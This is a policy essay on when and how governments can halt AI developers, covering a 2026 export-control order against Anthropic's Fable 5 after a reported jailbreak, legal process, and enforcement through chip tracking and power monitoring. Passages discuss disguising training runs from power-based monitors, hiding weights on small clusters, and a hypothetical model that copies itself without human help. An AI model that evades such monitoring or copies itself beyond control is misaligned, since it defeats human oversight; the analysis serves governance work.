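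Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had since trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic had also tried the task on other models, and all eight that it lists, including some much weaker ones and a Chinese one, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

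The order restricted access to two finished models. Anthropic could still train and test others, but its foreign researchers lost access to its best ones, and Rozenshtein points out that those researchers might include people needed to fix the problem. The order was also unrelated to any missing safety commitment. Anthropic had published a safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues had scored above those of all its rivals, so a law that halted only groups without such commitments would not have affected the company.

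### Law, evidence, reply and restart

An order to halt needs a legal basis, evidence that the government discloses, a chance for the developer to answer, and conditions for restarting. The June order met the last requirement best.

The legal basis of the Anthropic export controls directive was doubtful. Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending certain technology abroad. The law also treats releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose the requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which is private and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment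 to China, but never so broadly.

These rules are hard to apply to Fable 5 because its users never receive the model. The weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, and users get only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as its release. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the letter covered every foreign national.

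The department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its replies to enormous numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of this practice, called distillation. But the export rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude finished software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds the government's theory plausible for the weights and arguable for answers that would help someone attack computers, but he is less sure about ordinary use of the model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

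The Next Web (2026) reports that on 23 June a customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge to strike down the order. The government lifted the order a week later, leaving open a question the court might have settled.

The government disclosed hardly any evidence. The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic had to work out which report had prompted it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk rather than acting on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). That may well be true, but a company cannot correct an assessment it has not seen.

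Anthropic had some chance to answer if Sacks is right that officials first asked it to fix or withdraw the model. But it had no formal notice, and no time to object between the letter's issue and its taking effect. Other departments had no formal part in the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said these letters do not require their approval.

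A separate dispute shows why a chance to answer matters. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because officials believed the company could disable or alter its model during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could not do this, because it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic could easily have explained this, but it learned the reasons for the label only after it sued. Judge Rita Lin held that before a government labels an organisation a security risk, it must give notice, show its unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for haste.

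The June order ended better than it began, with what Perez calls a structured reopening conditioned on evidence. But the department published no list of steps that would end the order, so Anthropic had to negotiate them. The new classifier dealt with the fault that Amazon had found. Anthropic also agreed to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the letter of 30 June cites these promises as the basis for lifting the controls. The promises may be good, but they went well beyond the fault, and a company whose main product is switched off is in no position to bargain. In the Johns Hopkins suspension, by contrast, the demands followed from faults that inspectors had set out in writing.

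### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". The Commerce Department's AI centre tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration had lifted its restrictions by 8 July.

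OpenAI described the delay as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's treatment. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order of 12 June, so fear of a similar letter cannot fully explain the delay. But it knew what had happened to a competitor that refused a request. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in Executive Order 14409. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that a testing programme presented as voluntary is really an involuntary approval system.

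A request of this kind avoids all four requirements. Because it is not an order, there is no legal basis to dispute and nothing for a court to overturn. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory advance-approval system with no plausible basis in statute. An administration that gets the same result by asking does not have to defend it in court.

The executive order called for a framework to regulate such requests. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers, who may read it, and whether a participating developer may also share its models with other governments. Without seeing the rules, a new company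 could hardly comply with them, and voters could not judge whether they were too strict or too lax.

### Political misuse

A government could use its power to halt careless developers against developers it dislikes. The James Madison Institute argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a political tool for some later administration, even if its designers meant well. The temptation is unusually strong with AI because a few companies supply systems that millions of people use to write, search and argue.

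Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports this objection. The company's terms forbade the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to the country or indispensable to it. Anthropic publicly refused. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it.

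On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that these actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum, most of which it no longer defended. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, under a different law, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. Neither ruling concerned the June order, and a government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to decide what others may use.

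This history made the June order hard to interpret. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was hard to tell whether the government was acting for safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But less than two weeks later, it also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to hold back GPT-5.6. A mixture of motives seems most likely, and outsiders cannot separate them when the government does not publish its evidence.

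The best reply is that the United States had no halt law when this happened, so officials used the laws on exports and military purchasing, which have few standards suited to AI. A statute that required particular findings would give a judge something to check. If the law were limited to missing safety commitments, for example, an official could not invoke it against a company merely for its "arrogance", a word Hegseth used about Anthropic. But this works only if the statute makes itself the only route by which the government may stop an AI model for safety reasons. If Congress leaves export control as it is, an official with a weak case will use that instead.

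### Secrecy

Officials have good reason to withhold some evidence. A full description of a jailbreak would show attackers how to use it, and details of a classified test can reveal what an intelligence agency knows. An order to halt a dangerous model might therefore be justified by evidence the public cannot see.

That argument explains less of the secrecy in June than it seems to. A company has to know about a flaw to repair it, so hiding the details from Anthropic protected nobody. In the Pentagon case, the government eventually put its entire record on the court's public file, which suggests that it could have shown the record to the company from the start. A government can also publish the standard a model must meet without revealing how to defeat it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained of policy made through private letters to individual companies. He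 was objecting to the absence of rules that apply equally to everyone, and military secrecy doesn't prevent the government from writing such rules.

If some of the evidence must stay secret, a judge can read it privately, and the government can give the company a summary or show the original to company staff with security clearances. This is less fair than an open hearing, because the company may not be able to test every claim, but much fairer than a letter ordering a halt without giving reasons.

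Secrecy also harms safety. In June, other developers could not learn which fault had been serious enough to take a model off the market, so they could not check their own models for it. Even a government that cared only about preventing harm would have had reason to tell them.

### Speech and research

Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Cato had also joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case. Judge Lin accepted in that case that the government may not punish a company for what its executives say. Her ruling did not address the separate claim that AI models, or their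 code and answers, are themselves speech that the government may not restrict.

American courts have taken the second claim seriously for code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that an encryption program's source code was protected expression, and that requiring its author to get an export licence before publishing it was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision is not a binding precedent. The law is less settled for the output of AI models. In 2025, in an early ruling in a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

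A halt order is harder to defend the closer it comes to restricting ideas. The algorithms that researchers write down and discuss probably have constitutional protection, while a model's weights, which no person reads, probably have much less. An order against publishing a method would be a prior restraint, which forbids expression in advance instead of penalising it afterwards, and American courts are very suspicious of such restraints. Halting a training run stops a company from operating tens of thousands of chips but leaves its staff free to write and argue about whatever they like. Governments already apply the same principle when they limit what scientists may do with viruses.

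A halt also affects customers. Legion LegalTech argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some of the president's powers over foreign trade. The argument may fail because the June order did not rest on those powers, but the customers' loss is real. More than a hundred security researchers objected that the ban was hampering their legitimate work. Halting one careless group burdens speech and inquiry less than a general ban would, because people can still use other models, but access to other models does not help a scientist whose own project the government stops.

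### Rules written by the largest firms

If officials should halt groups only under a clear standard, someone has to write it, and the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. After the June episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a standard for judging jailbreaks. The standard would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

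These questions are sensible, but they also suit the firms that chose them. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique that led to the June order would score low for added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. A government that had adopted this standard would have had little reason to act. Amazon, whose researchers reported the flaw, is now helping to decide how serious such flaws are, although it invests in Anthropic and develops its own frontier models. Anthropic has also promised to provide staff, joint research teams and computing power for the government's tests. A regulator that depends on a company for this help may find it awkward to close that company's laboratory.

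Large firms could do more harm with a rule that was too strict than with one that was too lax. Anthropic proposes round-the-clock monitoring of the channels for reporting jailbreaks. If the law required this of every developer, the largest companies would hardly notice the expense, but a small competitor might have to stop because it couldn't afford it.

Without companies' input, officials would write worse rules because they would be guessing about technology they had never used. A government can use companies' evidence and still write the standard itself, publish a draft, and invite smaller developers, independent security researchers and customers to criticize it. Exempting groups whose models could not do serious harm would also remove much of large companies' advantage. Companies would still have some influence, but without a standard, a single company's report can be enough to take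 a competitor's product away from everyone, as the June order showed.

### AI in the state's own hands

Some people worry less about the research that a power to order halts would stop than about who would continue it. If a government can close private laboratories and keep its own, it could become the only organisation with the most advanced AI. Its army, police and intelligence service would then have abilities that no court, newspaper or opposition party could match.

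*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the United States might reach that position. Under a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, a president might direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, effectively banning such training without a law against it. Lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice. Hegseth's threat to use the same act against Anthropic shows that officials had at least considered using it against an AI company. The June episode was a small example of the problem. From 26 June until Fable 5 came back, federal agencies and approved companies could use the more powerful Mythos 5, while the public had neither model.

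Hastings-Woodhouse does not recommend a government project, and warns that a careless one might do more damage to national security than leaving development in private hands. The proposed safeguards would limit the state much as a halt law limits a company:

- Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal authority to refuse permission to train a new model.
- The project would have to make a positive case that each stage was safe before it began.
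- Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause.
- A worker with a safety concern could have a representative argue it, so that the worker stayed anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the complaint and not merely record it.

The simplest protection against a state monopoly is to apply the halt law to government laboratories on the same terms as private ones. If a missing safety commitment justifies stopping a company, it also justifies stopping the military. This would be hard to enforce, since a government can classify its own project and then investigate itself. The board would need members with security clearances, and it would need the right to take a refusal to Congress. Halting one careless group among several does not by itself create a state monopoly, but the danger grows if the government halts most of them or takes over the weights and chips of those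 it closes.

### The public's claim to decide

One reply to all these objections appeals to democracy. A developer that trains a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who have no vote in the company and may never use its products. If the government cannot halt the work, the company's executives decide for everyone whether that risk is acceptable. Citizens cannot remove a company's board for judging badly, as they can a government. On this view, the power to halt needs no special justification, because legislatures already decide which risks businesses may impose on the public, including those from drugs, aircraft and nuclear power.

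Some developers accept this. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, arguing that the government should be able to stop or discourage the release of any model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to have such a power, under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

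The argument supports a power that elected representatives have debated and limited much more than it supports a private letter from one cabinet secretary. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to demand the legal and technical basis for the order, which means that elected representatives did not know what it was. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to set the standards and the process.

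Public support for a halt law would also depend on what people thought it did. Pollsters could describe the same statute by asking "Should an AI company have to show that its systems are safe?" or "Should the government be able to switch off an AI service that you use at work?", and a majority might say yes to the first but not the second. A survey can guide a legislature only if the question specifies who would order the halt, what would trigger it and what people would lose. The developer would still need a hearing, because a majority can be mistaken about a technical danger or hostile to an unpopular company.

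### Acting before a court can

An AI model can do harm before a hearing ends, so officials who wait for a judge may act too late. But if they order a halt without waiting, they may destroy a business over a misunderstanding. How much proof they need before acting depends on whether the harm is reversible.

Suppose a court needs ten days to review a halt order and then decides correctly. If the government's fear about a model is justified, each day of use carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million a day. Switching the model off costs its users and developer $50 million a day, whether or not the fear is justified. Halting before the review is therefore better if the fear is more than 50% likely to be justified, because the expected loss from leaving the model on is then more than $50 million a day. A longer review doesn't change this threshold,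 but it makes it more expensive to halt a safe model or leave a dangerous one running.

Now suppose that the developer is about to publish the model's weights. Published weights can't be recalled, so a ruling ten days later would come too late. Suppose also that, if the fear is right, publication has a 50% chance of causing the same disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion. A ten-day delay costs $500 million, so halting first is better whenever p, the probability that the fear is right, is above 10%. If a judge can hear the case in one day, the delay costs only $50 million and the threshold drops to 1%. Faster review therefore lets a government halt irreversible steps on weaker evidence, because a mistaken order does less damage.

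The numbers are invented, but American law already draws a similar distinction. Judge Lin gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, which the group could move if it had advance notice. She found no comparable urgency in the Pentagon case. In June the government could point to a demonstrated jailbreak of a model already available to the public. That would have been a much stronger reason for haste if Fable 5 gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere. Officials could have given Anthropic a weekend to answer whether it did.

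A legislature could divide the decision. A technical agency would examine the model and write down its findings, and a named official would sign the order so that voters could hold someone responsible. The order would lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge heard the developer and agreed to extend it, with the burden of proof on the government. Judges know little about AI and tend to defer to officials on national security, as the appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon may illustrate. The court would therefore need technical advisers who work for neither side.

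A missing safety commitment seldom justifies halting a group without a hearing first. A company that has had no safety framework for a year is probably no more dangerous this week than last, so officials can send it their evidence and a deadline before ordering a halt. The exception is a group that could use the warning to put its work beyond the government's reach. For example, the start-up with the open-weight hacking tool could publish the weights on the first day of a ten-day notice period.

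## Whether a halt can be enforced

Once a halt order is lawful, officials still have to find the group, show that it is doing the forbidden work, stop it and keep it stopped. This may be quick with a well-known company, as when Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. It is much harder with a group that hides or has already finished its model.

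### Finding the group

Training a leading model takes equipment that is hard to hide. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Officials can use the manufacturers' sales records to trace chips to data centres. This doesn't work for smuggled chips, and Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

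Even smuggled chips need electricity, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether American utilities could find hidden training sites by their power use. To perform 10^27 operations within two years, a developer would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would use as much power as 26,000 homes. Satellites can readily detect facilities a third of that size. Parshall counts only about fifty industrial sites in the country big enough to conceal such a project, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

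The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 chips. It would use about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly 20 times as much as an average American household, and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year. A utility could easily spot that on a home's meter. The site would be harder to spot among businesses, since about 943,000 commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. But most businesses close at night, and in a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six used power nearly as steadily as a training site would.

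Utilities have tracked down hidden electricity use before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at as many as 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as 16 AI chips. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from different levels of its network to find where power was being lost, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

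Some training sites would escape this screening, so inspectors would have to visit likely buildings. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections the American workplace safety agency makes each year. The calculation leaves out groups that generate their own power, and it does not establish when privacy law would let officials see a customer's readings.

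Sixteen chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. To finish in a year, a group would have to run about 500 sites of this size at once. If inspectors had a 1% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

Nobody could therefore train a leading model unnoticed in a garage, at least with today's methods, although some people worried in the early 2010s that AGI could be built that way. Smaller jobs could still go unnoticed. The hypothetical start-up that used 10^23 operations to turn an open-weight model into a hacking tool could have done so on 16 chips in about six months.

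### Showing what the chips are doing

A company with a large data centre might claim to be serving customers when it is training a forbidden model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes checking with a power meter that the company does not control. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results. This makes the building's power use rise and fall in a rhythm that serving customers does not produce.

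In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of observations. The best disguise they tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day they still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with the disguise also took 93% to 267% more computing power.

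The lower false-alarm rate is essential. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate per period would produce nearly three false alarms a day at every honest data centre. At 0.1% a day, officials watching 1,000 honest data centres would get about one false alarm a day. An alarm should still only prompt an inspection, because other equipment can have a similar rhythm and Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a real data centre. An honest company could clear itself by showing that it spent enough of its chips' time on other work to rule out a large training run, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes as compute accounting.

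An order that prohibits only pre-training would still let a company improve its models through reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that this measure does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

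Outsiders find it even harder to establish how much of a company's research its own AI is doing. METR studied this at Anthropic with unusually good access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

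According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. Officials could then see evidence a company keeps from the public, but they might disagree about what it meant. An order against "automated AI research" would therefore be harder to enforce than one against a training run.

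### Stopping the work and recalling the model

A developer can stop a training run with a command. If the developer refuses, the owner of the data centre or the electricity company can cut the power. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model so they can resume from the last one. A company halted by mistake therefore loses time but keeps its work. However, a company that intends to defy the order can use the saved copy to continue training.

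A finished model is much harder to control. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. Such a small cluster uses too little power to stand out among ordinary businesses. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The government could order the developer to delete the weights, but nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone. Ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines, and the developer could keep one more easily than any thief could. Within its own borders, a government can at least question staff under oath and punish those who lie. That would deter most employees of a large company, but it would not prove that no copy survived.

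Even a developer's full compliance with a halt is not enough if it has already published the model's weights. Barnett thinks the worst case would be a dangerous model that could acquire computing power and copy itself without human help. A RAND report discusses extreme responses to such a model, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, but Barnett doubts that even these would work.

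Enforcement is therefore easiest before training finishes, which is also when officials have the least evidence of danger.

### Barnett's closing window

Barnett's main question is whether governments that one day decide to restrain AI will still be able to. The paper describes a possible system of restraint, based on an earlier proposal for an international agreement:

- States prohibit training runs above a compute threshold.
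- They move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.
- Monitoring devices check that nobody uses those chips for prohibited training.
- Officials track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites.
- States restrict research that would undermine the threshold, such as work on more capable general-purpose AI or on training across scattered sites.
- Each state applies these rules at home and lets others verify that it does.

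People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. The paper lists fifteen developments that could make the system unworkable, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Officials lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Operators defeat the monitoring |
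| The compute threshold | More efficient training; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by computing longer when in use | Training across many small sites; failure of limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run by itself | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection, or fail to punish violations |

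The developments that are almost irreversible all involve knowledge or software. A government can find missing chips or defeat a lobby, but it cannot make researchers forget a method. Barnett also argues that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, so governments should prepare early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

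MIRI wants all developers to stop, and Barnett's ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The argument about the point of no return would justify acting early in any year, so a government cannot use it to decide whether this is the right year. But the preparations would be useful even to people who reject MIRI's conclusion, because a government that wants to stop only careless groups also has to know who owns large numbers of chips. Such a government would need much less of the system, since it could inspect one known company without monitoring every data centre in the country.

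*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. It also accepts that large training runs could become undetectable within a decade if developers keep getting better at spreading them across many sites. Mueller's objection is convincing against a plan to supervise every computer, but weaker against a rule for clusters of thousands of specialised chips, which are still needed to train a leading model.

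### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If training a model with a given capability takes C operations today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, it will take C/g^t operations after t years. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years if efficiency triples each year, or about 2.8 × 10^22 if efficiency grows 60-fold each year.

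Both rates appear in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher. The lower one comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied pre-training from 2012 to 2023. For the higher one, Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training. Scher plotted the least computing power anyone had used to reach each of several ability levels on a benchmark index, and measured how fast that minimum fell.

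The results ranged from about 2× a year at one level to nearly 30,000× at another. The weighted average was almost 60× and the median was 16×. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two unusually inefficient models had inflated the average. Without them, it fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may train newer models specifically to do well on benchmarks, and models that reason at length shift some of the computation from training to use. Scher's forecast was 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

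In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since given a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, including how long a 16-chip site would take to train it two years from now.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed in two years | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
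| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 55 years |
| 10 times (Ho's later best guess) | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 20 times (Scher's forecast) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 60 times (Scher's weighted average) | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 weeks |

Small groups working out of garages would be unable to compete for a long time at the lowest rate, but could do so within two years at the highest. Officials would then have to search for thousands of small sites instead of watching a few large ones.

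A government could keep lowering its threshold as efficiency improved, but it would eventually be regulating people it has no reason to fear. The university laboratory in the earlier comparison of triggers trains its models with 10^21 operations. A threshold that began at 10^26 would fall to that level in ten and a half years at the lowest rate of improvement, and in under three at the highest. Even a fixed threshold would cover more and more developers, since the computing power behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It would also miss dangerous capabilities as they came to require less computing power.

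A halt may itself slow the erosion. Scher measured how quickly others catch up with an ability that somebody already has. Those who follow can train on the leading model's answers, and they know that the goal is achievable. If a halt prevents anyone from training the dangerous model, there is nothing to copy. The highest rates are therefore most relevant when the model already exists.

Small sites may also gain less from new methods than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the main recent improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. Another study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency over a decade, but at 10^16 operations the gain may have been only 20-fold. Ho warns that this work extrapolates from tiny experiments to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that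 researchers have historically needed a lot of computing power to develop and confirm the biggest advances, so a limit on computing would also slow the search for ways around it.

These estimates may all be out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss also falls when a company uses more computing power, so efficiency may not be improving seven times faster. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the pace should slow again, though it may not if AI has begun to speed up the research itself.

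### Limits on research

Since better methods weaken a compute threshold, Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But researchers can move to a country that does not cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of its classified research too. Even a state with no secret project would find it hard to prove that it has none.

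Interviews would reveal much less if AI did the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems could repeatedly improve their own software without new chips. If so, limits on hardware would no longer prevent very rapid progress. The finding that major advances need large experiments is evidence against this, though automated researchers might find ways to use smaller ones.

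Officials could monitor companies for automated research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's researchers use AI agents, what the agents cost relative to human labour and how many experiments the company runs. A law could make every frontier developer report such figures, and could limit how far AI may improve itself, as Amodei has proposed. Thousands of AI agents doing research would need a large data centre, so they would be easier to find than one person running a stolen model.

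Restrictions on research would most burden scientists who never planned to build anything dangerous. Methods that make training cheaper also let a university or hospital afford its own model. Ho thinks much of the recent progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. A ban on new algorithms would not cover that progress, while a ban on improving data could affect anybody who prepares a large dataset. Barnett wants narrow restrictions on research that increases general capabilities, but leaves their exact scope to others. When American officials tried to set similarly narrow limits on research into dangerous viruses, they suspended tuberculosis studies that microbiologists considered safe.

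A government that wants to stop only one group can avoid most of these drawbacks. It can forbid the group to train or run models above a small size and leave the staff free to think, write and publish. This limit is easier to check and defend in an American court than a ban on the research itself. But the staff may then take their ideas to developers that are still working.

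## What happens to rivals and other countries when one group is stopped

When a government halts an AI group, the group's customers, staff and chance of building the most powerful AI mostly pass to its rivals. Whether the halt makes the world safer depends on how careful those rivals are.

### A formula for displacement

Suppose several groups are trying to build the first AI powerful enough to cause a disaster. One group has probability w of getting there first, and if it does, its AI will cause a disaster with probability r. If a government halts this group for good, its chance of being first passes to other groups, whose AI would cause a disaster with probability s. The halt replaces the group's contribution to the total risk, w × r, with w × s. If nothing else changes, the total risk therefore changes by w(s − r).

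With w = 0.3, r = 0.20 and s = 0.10, the change is 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.03, so the halt lowers the chance of disaster by three percentage points. If half of the group's share instead passes to a rival with a 30% risk, and the other half still goes to groups averaging 10%, the average risk of those who take over is 20%. That is the same as the halted group's risk, so the halt doesn't change the chance of disaster. If the riskier rival picks up more than half, the halt makes a disaster more likely. Officials cannot tell which of these cases they are in if they study only the group they mean to stop.

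The formula leaves out several effects, most importantly delay. Halting the leading group would probably make the first dangerous AI arrive later. Suppose the total risk is 15% and displacement leaves it unchanged. If the halt delays dangerous AI by six months, and safety research in that time cuts every remaining group's risk by a tenth, the total falls to 13.5%.

A halt also changes how hard the other groups race. In the race model, removing one of five teams lowered the risk because the remaining four had less reason to neglect safety. But a rival that had been resigned to second place might hurry to take the lead before the halted group returns, which would raise s.

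A stopped group's staff and knowledge move elsewhere too. Researchers who join a careful company make it more likely to win and have to work under its rules. If they instead start a new company in a country without any rules, much of the risk moves with them. A halt order that leaves researchers free to publish, as an American court would probably require, also lets every rival read their methods.

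The formula counts only the first powerful AI, so a careless group with little chance of being first barely affects the result. If Sotala and Yampolskiy are right that nearly all such systems must be safe, stopping a group that would have come third is also worthwhile.

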